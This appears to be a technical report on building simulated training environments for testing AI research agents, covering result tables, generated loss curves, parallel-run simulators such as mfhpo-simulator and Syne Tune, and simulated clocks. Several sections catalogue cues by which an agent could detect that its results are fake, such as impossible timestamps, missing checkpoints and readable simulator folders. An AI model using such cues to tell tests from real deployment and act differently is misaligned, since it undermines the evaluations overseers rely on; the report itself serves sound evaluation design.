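The most direct test for memorisation is to ask a model for its answer before it has seen any results. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) did this with published tables of machine learning results. No model recalled the best configuration, though blind guesses recovered 48% to 68% of the available improvement. But when the task named a well-known mathematical test function, the model gave its exact optimum. *DASH* (2026) ran a similar check on tables of chemistry experiments, asking the model to rank 40 candidates before it saw a result. The model did not meet the criterion for memorisation on any dataset.

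A model can make good blind guesses from general knowledge. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 GPU-hours, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of proposed changes. When the model saw no earlier results from the collection, its ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the measured ranking. The correlation rose to 0.77 when it saw results from the same environment. The model had presumably never seen these experiments before, so the 0.51 probably reflects its general knowledge of machine learning, which an evaluator would want to measure.

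There is also evidence that models use the results they look up. *LM-Searcher* (2025) trained a language model for architecture search and found that its performance dropped sharply when designs were paired with the wrong accuracies. This would not have affected a model that relied on memory alone. However, none of this rules out partial memory, such as a vague idea of which designs do well in a well-known table. The safe solution is a private table, but the evaluator then has to run all the training to build it.

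### The objection from AgentHPOBench

In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) think that tables test the wrong thing. They think a table cannot show whether an agent can read the evidence from one experiment and use it to design the next, because it leaves out real code execution, text logs and step-by-step interaction.

Their benchmark runs 30 real code repositories from recent machine learning research. Each task starts with a baseline run. The agent reads the settings, results and logs, then chooses new settings from a fixed list of options, and the benchmark trains the model again. The agent does this five times. To keep the cost down, each run uses about 10% of the original training budget. The score is

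(final result − baseline) ÷ (published result − baseline)

with limits of −1 and 1. An agent scores 0 if it ends where it started and 1 if it matches the published result.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 12 agents, 0.41, and beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.31. The best conventional search algorithm scored only 0.02, but the scoring probably exaggerates this gap because only the fifth attempt counts, even if an earlier one was better. Random search, for instance, would normally keep the best of its five tries, but here it is scored on its last.

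Huai and colleagues retested Sonnet and two other agents with the full training budget. All three scored higher, with Sonnet rising to 0.47. However, Sonnet beat the baseline on the same share of tasks as before, and the other two beat it on slightly fewer. Shorter training had therefore changed the scores somewhat, even though every run was real.

Huai and colleagues also hid the results and logs of the five attempts from Qwen3-32B, and its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05. This supports their view that agents learn from feedback. But they hid the results and logs together, so the experiment does not show that an agent needs the logs, which most tables lack.

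Much of the objection applies to existing tables rather than to tables in general. LLMSYS-HPOBench stores a log for every configuration, and the agents in AutoLLMResearch work step by step and get extra details after each lookup. AgentHPOBench doesn't let agents change the code. In principle, someone could run every permitted combination of settings for a task and store the logs, crashes included, though most tasks have far too many combinations. A table can't work once the agent can write its own code, because nobody can list in advance the programs it might write.

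### How an agent could recognise a recorded result

None of these studies measured whether an agent can tell a lookup from a real run, so the cues below are inferred from how tables work. In a capability test, the evaluator can avoid this problem by telling the agent that the results are recordings. The cues matter when the agent has to believe that the training is real.

**Requests outside the table.** Suppose the table for the 14-day project holds eight runs, and the agent asks for a learning rate between two of the recorded ones. An error message would look strange, because real training code accepts any reasonable learning rate. The evaluator could restrict the agent to a list of approved configurations, much as Wang and colleagues did when they had a model pick 3 of 16 candidates. The test would then measure how well the agent chooses among other people's ideas, but no longer whether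 it has good ideas itself. A longer list helps, but the compute required grows quickly. Five settings with five values each make 3,125 combinations, and at 83 GPU-hours per run the table would take 260,000 GPU-hours, compared with 670 for the original eight runs.

Returning the nearest recorded run, as LLMSYS-HPOBench does, avoids the error message but can give slightly different requests identical results. An agent that changes the learning rate slightly and gets exactly the same loss curve may realise that the result is a recording. If it doesn't, it may conclude that the learning rate has no effect, which is worse for a test of research skill. The log may also print the recorded run's learning rate instead of the one the agent chose. A surrogate model would give a different result for each request, but those results would be predictions, not records of actual runs.

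**Repeated runs.** A single stored log per configuration would fail the noise check that many of Prime Intellect's agents made. Storing three seeds increases the compute for the eight-run table from 670 to 2,000 GPU-hours, and random draws would still return the same run twice in a row a third of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by never reusing a run, but then it has nothing to return for a fourth request. Even runs with the same seed differ slightly, so the evaluator also needs several runs with the same seed.

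**Speed.** A lookup takes milliseconds, and even a deliberate delay of two minutes is far too short for a run of 3 × 10⁵ seconds:

3 × 10⁵ s ÷ 120 s = 2,500

In the logs, the GPU would appear to train 2,500 times faster than it can. Each step would take 3 milliseconds instead of 7.5 seconds, and the model would process 167 million tokens a second instead of 67,000.

Rewriting the timestamps does not remove this cue. If the evaluator compresses them into two minutes, the log shows an impossible training speed. If the evaluator leaves them unchanged, the log shows a run that took place months before the agent launched it. The best option is to shift them all by the same amount, so that the run starts when the agent launches it and still lasts three and a half days. This preserves the step times and training speed, but the evaluator must also shift the dates on checkpoints and other files. The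 log would also end three and a half days in the future, unless the evaluator moves the agent's clock forward by that much.

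## Generating loss curves that no run produced

If the agent in the 14-day project requests a ninth configuration, a table of finished runs has no result to return, but a generator can always produce one. The generator has to produce a whole loss curve, not just the final score that many surrogate models predict, because the agent may monitor the run and stop it early.

*NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (Yan, White and colleagues, 2021) describes generators that produce the whole curve. They were built for comparing search algorithms, including some that train many network designs briefly and finish training only the promising ones. Those algorithms need full curves, which NAS-Bench-101 lacks. One of the paper's benchmarks, NAS-Bench-311, covers 10¹⁸ designs for classifying images, and its generator was trained on about 60,000 recorded runs. The curves discussed here show validation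 accuracy, which rises as the loss falls, but the method works for either.

### How NAS-Bench-x11 builds a curve

The method starts by compressing the recorded curves. Yan and colleagues stack them into a large grid, with one row per run and one column per epoch. A 100-epoch curve is then a row of 100 numbers, but the rows resemble each other so much that most of those numbers are redundant. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, finds a few basis curves whose weighted sums reproduce all the rows as closely as possible. With six basis curves,

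curve ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₆v₆

Every design uses the same basis curves v₁ to v₆, and only the coefficients c₁ to c₆ differ. For example, one coefficient might mostly set the height of the curve, and another how early it climbs.

Yan and colleagues chose six basis curves because curves rebuilt from six best matched averages over several seeds. With more, the sum began to reproduce the random jitter of the one recorded run, so compression also removes noise.

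Next, a set of decision trees learns to predict the six coefficients from a description of the design. For a design that nobody has trained, the program predicts the coefficients, multiplies each basis curve by its coefficient and adds the results. The sum is a smooth curve that estimates the average loss curve over many seeds.

The last step adds noise back to the rebuilt curves. Subtracting each rebuilt curve from its original leaves a residual, which serves as a sample of the noise. Yan and colleagues tried three ways of generating similar noise. One draws each epoch's noise independently, with a spread measured across all designs. Another fits a distribution to whole residual curves, so it can preserve any correlation between neighbouring epochs. The third estimates a separate spread for each design from a ten-epoch window. Fitting whole residual curves worked best for NAS-Bench-311.

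A query takes under a second. The program can draw new noise each time, so an agent that repeats a run can get a slightly different curve, which a single stored log cannot provide.

### How close the generated curves came

Yan and colleagues tested the predictions on held-out designs. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the generator orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

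| Benchmark and input | Recorded runs | Tau, average over epochs | Tau, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-311, design only | about 60,000 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| NAS-Bench-111, design only | 1,101 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| NAS-Bench-111, with four recorded accuracies | 1,101 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| NAS-Bench-NLP11, design only | 14,322 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| NAS-Bench-NLP11, with three epochs of real training | 14,322 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

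A tau of 0.79 means that about 89% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.42 means 71%. Even a perfect generator would score below 1, because the real results contain noise. On 500 designs with five real runs each, NAS-Bench-311 ranked the final results slightly better (0.718) than the average of four real runs did (0.712). In the last row of the table, a little real training at the start made the rest of the curve much easier to predict, which is encouraging for evaluators.

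Whether the noise is realistic has to be checked separately. Yan and colleagues took designs with several real runs and compared the spread of real and generated curves at each epoch, using a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions. NAS-Bench-311 averaged less than 1 (the paper gives both 0.905 and 0.503), compared with 16.4 for its predecessor, NAS-Bench-301. But this measure treats every epoch separately, so it would miss a difference such as real noise drifting slowly while generated noise jumped about. Yan and colleagues also examined the NAS-Bench-301 data for this kind of drift and found that very little noise carried over from one epoch to the next.

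"NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves" also counts curves whose best accuracy is far above their final accuracy, with the threshold for this gap set so that 5% of real curves exceed it. Among generated curves, 7% exceed it in NAS-Bench-311 and 10% in NAS-Bench-211, a benchmark built only to test the method. An agent would need to see hundreds of curves to notice such a difference, and it sees eight in the 14-day project.

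Yan and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to test methods that share its internal techniques. The warning also applies to agents. An agent that fits decision trees to the benchmark's results would probably do better than it would on real training, because decision trees also produced those results.

### A formula for the final loss

Few evaluators have 60,000 recorded runs of language models, but a published formula can give a final loss without any. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

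loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite text. For the example model, with N = 10⁹ and D = 2 × 10¹⁰,

loss = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants from data they reconstructed from the original plots. They found that the published formula fitted the data poorly because the original fitting program had stopped too early and the published constants were rounded too much. In the example, changing the exponent in the last term from 0.28 to 0.284 lowers the predicted loss by 0.05. The result of a fit can also depend on its starting point, so the standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes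 it, starts from every point on a grid (4,500 points for this formula) and keeps the best result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined an ambiguity in the sizes of the original models and found that the main conclusions still held.

A log with an error of 0.05 might not look suspicious on its own. A bigger problem for the 14-day project is that all eight configurations have the same N and D, so the formula gives each a final loss of 2.58, and the agent would find that the learning rate makes no difference.

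### Why the formula cannot trace a run

If an evaluator keeps N fixed and increases D, the formula gives the final losses of separate finished runs, which can look like the loss curve of a single run. For the example model, the formula gives 3.07 for a run that ends after a tenth of the text, 2.69 for one that ends after half and 2.58 for one that uses all of it.

The difference comes from the learning-rate schedule. Most runs start with a high learning rate and gradually lower it, which reduces the loss further. On a typical cosine schedule, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end. Halfway through a run of 20 billion tokens, it is still at 55% of its peak, whereas in a run planned for 10 billion tokens it would already have fallen to a tenth. The real loss at the halfway point should therefore be above 2.69 and fall more steeply later. The formula is also wrong at the start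 of the run, where it gives a loss of about 12.5 after the first step of half a million tokens, while a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.8.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a formula that does describe a run in progress:

loss(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^−α − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. R(t) is the extra reduction in loss from lowering the learning rate. Each cut adds to R(t) in proportion to its size, but the reduction arrives gradually. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues cut the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ after 8,000 steps. The reduction grew from zero to about 0.09 over the following steps, then levelled off, so a generated curve that fell by the full 0.09 at the cut would be wrong.

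Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to three real runs of a model and could then predict the model's loss curves under schedules not used in the fit, including runs three times as long. The average error was 0.004 to 0.005 for models of 25 million to 400 million parameters. But the formula has no term for model size, so an evaluator would need a few real runs for each size.

### Predicting a curve from the whole configuration

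*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) describes a small language model trained to predict a run's loss from its full list of settings, including the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), the batch size and the schedule. The model predicts how far the loss will be from the value given by a Chinchilla-style formula. Zhang and colleagues built it to help researchers choose settings, but it can also generate a whole loss curve by predicting the loss at many steps.

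The predictor learned from 3,225 real runs with models of up to 430 million parameters. On larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, its average error was about 0.02 for the final loss and 0.04 for points along the curve. It also ranked the final losses well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on its two data sources. But its predictions tended to favor learning rates that were too high for the larger models, possibly because the small models in its training data use higher rates. In the 14-day project, this error could give the agent a wrong answer to the question it is studying.

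Accuracy also depends on having seen similar runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. It scored 0 if it did no better than repeating the last value it saw, and 1 if it was perfect. A retrained version of Zhang and colleagues' predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings) and 0.28 when those runs were left out.

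General language models did better without special training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on loss curves, compared with 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to its prompt cut its error by 39%. This suggests a compromise in which the evaluator trains each configuration for the first 20% of its run and generates the rest of the curve, saving four fifths of the computation. Zhao and colleagues instead intended the predictions to help agents decide which runs to stop. Their results were also much weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and the curves are noisier, with a best score of 0.43.

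### The common shape of real curves

Real loss curves turn out to be surprisingly regular. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models of about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each for the length that made best use of its computation. They then rescaled the curves:

rescaled loss = (loss − L₀) ÷ (final loss − L₀)

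L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The curves for all model sizes fell on top of one another when plotted against the fraction of training completed. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less in the later part of training than the curves for different seeds of a single model.

An evaluator can use this to generate loss curves with little compute. Suppose a small recorded run has a rescaled loss of 1.3 halfway through. With L₀ = 1.69 and a final loss of 2.58, the example model's loss at the halfway point should be 1.69 + 1.3 × (2.58 − 1.69) = 2.85, well above the 2.69 obtained by tracing the Chinchilla formula.

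The agent can use the same regularity to check a generated curve, by training a small model itself and comparing the shapes. Large models follow the pattern too. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, found it in a family of language models and used departures from the common shape as an early sign of faulty training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models of up to 375 billion parameters, describes similar behaviour.

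But the curves share a shape only when the settings suit the model size and the amount of training text, and each learning rate schedule produces its own shape. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate badly, the curves no longer shared a shape, even for small models whose final losses barely changed. An evaluator who gave all eight configurations the common shape would therefore hide the differences the agent is looking for.

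### What a convincing curve needs

Some of the noise has to carry over from step to step, because real runs have slower deviations as well as jitter. Independent random noise at each point almost disappears when the agent averages over 100 steps. Qiu and colleagues' very close match between model sizes depends on these slower deviations, because dividing a curve by its own final value removes some of its noise only if deviations at different times in the run are related. Jitter should also line up between runs that train on the same text in the same order, because the same difficult batches come at the same steps.

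A generator should also vary the size of the differences between seeds during the run, rather than adding equal noise throughout. In NAS-Bench-301, the noise shrank steadily as training went on. Qiu and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate also reduces the variation.

Spikes are harder to imitate because their timing varies so much. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier K2 model, counts a spike wherever the loss is far enough above its usual level, and found most spikes in the first 40% of training. In *K2-Horizon*, the most similar model had only 52% of its spikes in that period. In *K2-V2*, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch pushes on the parameters, spiked at similar stages of training to the loss, so a simulated log that includes the gradient norm should show it spiking at those stages too.

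Engineers also react to spikes. *COPUS* (2026) distinguishes narrow spikes, which disappear by themselves, from wide ones, which need intervention. It reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had about 20 spikes, and that each time its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. An agent might do the same, and the generator would then have to produce the loss curve that follows. Repeating the spike every time would be unrealistic. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint.

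Failed runs are a related problem. Zhang and colleagues removed unstable and interrupted runs from their data, so their predictor was not trained on any. An evaluator who adds failures by hand could easily make them too obvious. Zhao and colleagues asked language models to tell failing runs from healthy ones at a point 2% of the training budget before the failure. The best models ranked the failing run as the riskier of a pair only 73% of the time. In the example run, 2% is 800 steps, or 100 minutes.

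The measurements in a log also have to be consistent with each other. Training loss and validation loss on similar text should stay close together if the model reads new text at every step, but may separate if it reads the same text repeatedly. Scores on downstream tasks, such as answering questions, need their own curves. Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) point out that some tasks improve steadily while others level off or get worse, even when the validation loss follows a smooth curve. Their predictor, which uses earlier task scores and the losses on individual tokens, had an average error of 2.0 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

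### Whether a language model could tell

No published study appears to have tested whether language models can tell synthetic loss curves from real ones. The test would need few resources because thousands of real logs are public. An evaluator could show a model a real and a generated curve for the same configuration and ask which is real, where random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The closest evidence suggests that strong models would notice large errors. Zhao and colleagues showed nine models two real curves from one sweep, along with the two sets of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. Five were right more than 80% of the time, and three performed at chance. A model that can do this might also notice a curve that does not match its settings. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) found that language models could spot false spikes and unreasonable trends in plots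 of forecasts, though these were not training curves.

A test with pairs would also avoid a problem that Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) had in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* when they asked models to label tables of data as real or synthetic. On census data, Llama labelled most samples synthetic, and a model that does this catches nearly every fake even if it can't tell fake data from real.

Statistical tests alone may not expose a well-made fake run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tried to catch scientists who submit invented training runs. When the invented runs reused genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors tried could separate them from honest ones. The networks were very small, though, and copying genuine statistics is closer to replaying a recorded log than to generating a new one.

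Repeating part of the training did catch the fakes. The checker restarts from a saved checkpoint, trains for a few steps and compares the result with what the scientist submitted. If a fraction s of the run is invented and the checker tests k random segments, the chance of catching it is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. Five segments give a 97% chance of catching a run that is half invented, and one segment is enough to catch a fully generated run.

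An agent with a real GPU could do this in the 14-day project, where ten steps take 75 seconds. It might not need to, because a generator that writes only a log has no parameters to save, so the agent would find no checkpoint to load. Checking for a checkpoint is an ordinary precaution. Garikaparthi and colleagues' instructions for auditing agents' work in ResearchGym include checking that logs progress realistically and that checkpoints have plausible sizes and timestamps.

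### New ideas get invented verdicts

A generator cannot return a discovery that is absent from its data, even if its curves are indistinguishable from real ones. Suppose the agent invents an optimizer that would lower the loss by 0.1. NAS-Bench-x11 could not represent the new optimizer, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for it, so the formula's prediction would not change. A language model could read the code and write a believable log, but the log would be a guess based on earlier research, and the agent would mistake it for evidence about its optimizer.

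Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor probably cannot handle a new architecture or dataset. Its errors are also likely to be worst for the best ideas, because important discoveries usually cannot be predicted from earlier results. A test that grades agents on generated results may therefore favour conventional ideas over good ones.

Language models can predict the effects of some changes from a description alone. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model from step 150 on. The forecasters saw only a part of the loss curve from before the change took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still picked the better run in all 36 pairs, and Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, while the actual increase was 0.116. This is impressive, but an experienced researcher would also expect such a change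 to do harm. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasting designs that nobody has run a future step.

Systems that use predicted results to speed up research still run some experiments for real for this reason. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a program's terminal output, including training logs and error messages, without running the program. For new programs on tasks it had seen in training, its output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The system runs a program for real whenever the model predicts a new best score. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) similarly runs a few of the proposals that its predictor rates highest and uses the results to improve later predictions.

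An evaluator could adopt the same rule, but each real run in the 14-day project would again mean waiting 3.5 days. The rule would also miss good ideas that the generator wrongly predicted would fail. Without real runs, the evaluator can still grade how the agent designed its experiment and whether it reported the log accurately, but not whether its idea was good.

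## Keeping parallel experiments in the right order

A search on NAS-Bench-101 measures elapsed time by adding up recorded training times, which works as long as it runs one experiment at a time. An agent with two GPUs can run two experiments at once, and they may not finish in the order it launched them. A table of recorded results returns each result as soon as the agent asks for it, regardless of when the run would have finished. The agent then plans its next run with information it would not yet have in a real project.

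### Two machines and four runs

Suppose the agent in the 14-day project varies the amount of training text, so its runs differ in length. It launches run A (84 hours) on one machine and run B (60 hours) on the other. When a machine becomes free, it launches C (30 hours) and later D (50 hours). With real training, the project goes like this:

| Hour | Event | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B start | none |
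| 60 | B finishes, C starts on its machine | B |
| 84 | A finishes, D starts on its machine | B, A |
| 90 | C finishes | B, A, C |
| 134 | D finishes | B, A, C, D |

In the real project, the agent has to choose C knowing only B's result, or leave a machine idle for 24 hours. An instant lookup returns the results in the order A, B, C, D, so the agent already knows A's result when it chooses C, and C's when it chooses D. If A and B use different learning rates, this makes choosing C much easier, because the agent can see which rate worked better instead of guessing.

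Sorting the results by finishing time afterwards does not fix this, because the agent might have chosen a different run if it had known less. Watanabe's thesis, *Significant Runtime Reduction for Asynchronous Multi-Fidelity Optimization on Zero-Cost Benchmarks* (2023), contrasts this problem with planning in batches. If the agent waited for both A and B before planning C and D, the order within each pair would not matter, and an evaluator could work out the timing later from the recorded run times.

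The simplest correct method is to make the program sleep for the recorded length of each run. Researchers often do this, but here it would take the full 134 hours. Dividing every sleep by 1,000 would cut that to eight minutes, but the agent would still think at its normal speed, so five minutes of thought would use up 83 hours of simulated time, and A would finish long before C started.

### How mfhpo-simulator orders the results

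*Python Wrapper for Simulating Multi-Fidelity Optimization on HPO Benchmarks without Any Wait* (Watanabe, 2023) introduced mfhpo-simulator, a program for testing algorithms that search for good training settings. It returns results in the right order almost without waiting. *Fast Benchmarking of Asynchronous Multi-Fidelity Optimization on Zero-Cost Benchmarks* (Watanabe, Mallik and colleagues, 2024) extended it to algorithms that take a long time to choose settings.

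The program keeps a running total of simulated time for each worker, which is a process that runs one job at a time. For worker p,

T_p = sum of (run time + decision time) over all of p's jobs

The run time comes from the table, and the decision time is how long the search algorithm actually took to choose the job. The next job goes to the worker with the smallest T_p, because that worker would be free first. Each worker looks up its result immediately but holds it until its T_p is the smallest.

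In the example, ignoring decision times, machine 1's total is 84 and machine 2's is 60 after the first two lookups. Machine 2 has the smaller total, so the program returns B and holds A. C then raises machine 2's total to 90, so machine 1 now has the smaller total and the program returns A. D raises machine 1's total to 134, so the program returns C next and D last.

Watanabe proves that if decisions take no time, a search algorithm with P workers has exactly N − P results when it chooses its Nth job (for N greater than P). With two machines (P = 2), the algorithm should have one result when it chooses C, the third job, and two when it chooses D, the fourth. With an instant lookup, it would have two results when it chooses C and three when it chooses D.

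When the algorithm takes time to choose each job, machines may have to queue for their next one. Suppose A took only 60.5 hours and the algorithm spent an hour choosing C. A would finish halfway through that hour, and machine 1 would have to wait until hour 61 for the algorithm to start choosing its next job. The program releases A's result while the algorithm is still choosing C, so the algorithm can use it when choosing D. With P workers, a machine never waits longer than P − 1 times the duration of the longest decision.

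A search algorithm may also resume a partly trained model. If it has trained a model for 20 epochs and then extends the run to 100, a real experiment would load the checkpoint and continue from epoch 21. The simulator imitates this by subtracting the time already spent. If the table lists 10 hours for 20 epochs and 50 hours for 100, the simulator adds 40 hours to the worker's total. It also checks that the shorter run would have finished by then in simulated time, since otherwise there would be no checkpoint to load. Subtracting the time is valid only if the longer run continues the shorter one, which is not the case in NAS-Bench-101.

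### Accuracy and speed

Watanabe and colleagues compared the simulator with the slow method, in which workers really sleep. They gave 100 jobs to four workers and drew the run times from uniform, exponential, Pareto and lognormal distributions. They also tried a search algorithm that took up to five seconds per decision. The results came back in the right order every time, and the relative error in the simulated times was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, or at most five milliseconds for a typical five-second job.

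The Pareto distribution was the hardest test because it produces mostly short jobs and an occasional very long one. Without the simulator, a job that should have taken several minutes returned immediately, before dozens of shorter jobs.

The speed-up depends on how the simulator runs. In its normal mode, it works with the search algorithm's own parallel code, and the workers coordinate through shared files. In the other mode, a single process simulates all the workers. On a mathematical test function with simulated run times of up to an hour, the normal mode was 6,700 times faster than sleeping, and the single-process mode was 130,000 times faster. But the single-process mode did not reproduce the correct results when the function included random noise, because random seeds take effect differently in a single process.

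The main experiments ran eight search algorithms on several tables and surrogates, with one to eight workers and 30 random seeds. They finished about 1,300 times faster than with sleeping, which would have taken roughly 1,800 years of processor time. The speed-up fell from 3,300 times with one worker to 320 times with eight, because more workers shorten the simulated project while the real computation stays about the same.

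The number of workers also affected which algorithms did best. DEHB, an evolutionary method, fell from the top group with one worker to the bottom group with eight. Agent rankings might also change with the number of GPUs, so a test on one GPU may not show which agent would do best with eight. However, Watanabe and colleagues did not measure how much an algorithm's score changes when results arrive in the wrong order, so it is unclear how serious that error is.

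### Syne Tune's queue of events

Some libraries for tuning training settings include a simulator. *Syne Tune*, by Salinas, Seeger and colleagues, describes a library from Amazon whose simulator uses a simulated clock and a queue of events sorted by time. When a run starts, the simulator looks up all the run's results, including the intermediate ones, and puts each in the queue at the time it would have appeared. As the clock advances, the simulator delivers every event that is due. It also measures the real time the search algorithm takes to make its decisions and adds that to the simulated clock.

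If A reports its loss every 12 hours, its events are at hours 12, 24, 36 and so on to 84. By hour 60, the search algorithm has received five of the seven reports. If it stops A then, the simulator deletes the last two events and frees the machine, as Syne Tune's source code shows. Salinas and colleagues also compared their simulator with sleeping workers, and it produced nearly the same results in about 17 seconds instead of 6.25 hours.

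Watanabe and colleagues say the disadvantage is that researchers must rewrite their search algorithm to fit the library. With mfhpo-simulator, they only need to wrap the function that would have trained the model.

### When an agent chooses the runs

All these speed-ups are for search algorithms, many of which decide almost instantly. An agent thinks for much longer, which limits the gain. The 14-day project includes about four hours of thinking, so removing all the waiting makes it at most 84 times faster. Some search algorithms are limited in the same way. Syne Tune's *Benchmarking with Simulator Backend* notes that simulations take considerably longer when the algorithm fits a statistical model before each choice.

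Thinking time can also change the order of the results. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *ASAP* that when a language model chooses the settings, its total thinking and tool-use time can equal or exceed that of the experiments. In the two-machine example, suppose C took 23.5 hours instead of 30. If the agent chose C instantly, C would finish at hour 83.5, just before A. If it thought for an hour before choosing C, A would finish first. The same agent could therefore see results in a different order when its provider's servers are slow. An evaluator could avoid this by counting each token as a fixed amount of simulated time.

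mfhpo-simulator does count decision time, but it assumes that the search algorithm only thinks between getting a result and requesting the next job. An agent might spend 20 minutes writing code while A and B train. The simulator would return B almost immediately and then add those 20 minutes after hour 60, although a real agent would have done the work during the first 60 hours. The ASAP system also works during runs. It predicts the result of the current run, plans the next one from the prediction, and keeps the plan if the prediction turns out to be close enough. In addition, the simulator has a limit on how long a worker may wait without news. If the agent thinks for longer than that, the worker returns infinity as its result, and the agent would see a run with an infinite loss.

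Simulators may also fail to provide partial logs. At hour 60 of a real project, the agent could read 71% of A's loss curve, which might be enough to tell whether A will beat B. mfhpo-simulator returns one result at the end of each job, so the agent would see nothing of A until hour 84. Syne Tune can deliver intermediate results, but only if the table contains them. AgentHPOBench (Huai et al.) avoids the ordering problem by having the agent make its attempts one after another, so it can't test how well an agent manages parallel runs.

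An agent that can read partial logs will also try to cancel bad runs. mfhpo-simulator adds a job's full run time to the worker's total when the job starts and can't subtract any of it later. It also assumes that no worker fails or joins partway through, so it can't simulate a crashed machine or an agent that rents a third GPU. OptunaHub's *Async Optimization Benchmark Simulator*, a version of the tool last updated in April 2026, can include runs that the search algorithm stopped early, but the evaluator still has to supply a run time for each of them. Syne Tune's queue is a better starting point for a test that lets agents cancel runs.

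Generated results cause a different problem because they can take time to produce. mfhpo-simulator assumes that lookups are nearly instant, and Watanabe gives an example in which a slow one breaks the order. Three workers are free, each decision takes 10 seconds, and the first job should take 3 seconds, so its result is due at second 13. If the lookup takes 25 seconds, the result arrives too late for the third decision, which starts at second 20. This happened in practice with a surrogate model that took 20 seconds to load. A language model writing a long training log could easily take as long. The single-process mode avoids the problem because it finishes each lookup before doing anything else.

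An agent with access to the simulator's files could also read results early. mfhpo-simulator stores each result on disk as soon as it looks it up, in a folder whose default name includes "mfhpo-simulator-info". The agent could open the folder at simulated hour 1 and find A's final result, and it would learn from the folder's name that the runs are simulated. The basic version of Syne Tune's simulator has the same weakness, because it writes a run's entire output to a file when the run starts. This never mattered before because search algorithms don't look through folders. An evaluator testing agents would have to run the simulator on a separate machine and copy each line of the log across only when it is due.

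mfhpo-simulator also leaves the computer's clock unchanged, so an agent that checked the time after D finished would see that the 134-hour project had taken only as long as its own thinking.

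## Skipping idle time: the simulated clocks of Gaia2 and SCLATE

mfhpo-simulator and Syne Tune keep simulated time in their own records, and a search algorithm has no other clock to compare it with. An agent sees dates in its instructions, in file listings and in the output of clock commands, and it may write code while its experiments run. Two newer systems keep a simulated clock for agents that work this way. Meta's Gaia2 counts the agent's thinking as time and speeds up when the agent asks to wait. Apple's SCLATE skips ahead whenever nothing is happening, and makes ordinary programs report the simulated date. Their developers tested them on assistant and coding tasks rather than training runs, so everything below about the 14-day project is an inference.

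### Gaia2 counts thinking as time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and taxi booking, and 800 tasks written by people. The simulated world keeps running while the agent thinks, so a friend may reply or a driver may cancel before the agent decides what to do. In one task, the agent asks colleagues which of them will order a taxi, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

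Gaia2 runs on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). The platform treats everything that happens as an event and keeps future events in a queue sorted by time (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, *ARE*, 2025). An event can have a fixed time or depend on another event, as when a reply comes a minute after the agent's message. When a task sets a precise time, the agent has to act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after it. An agent that spends a minute thinking when an action is due fails, even if it makes the right decision.

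If the clock followed real time, an agent could also fail because its model provider had an outage. ARE therefore stops the clock while the model writes a response, then moves it forward by the time the response took, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. In a second mode, each action moves the clock forward one second, however long the model took to respond.

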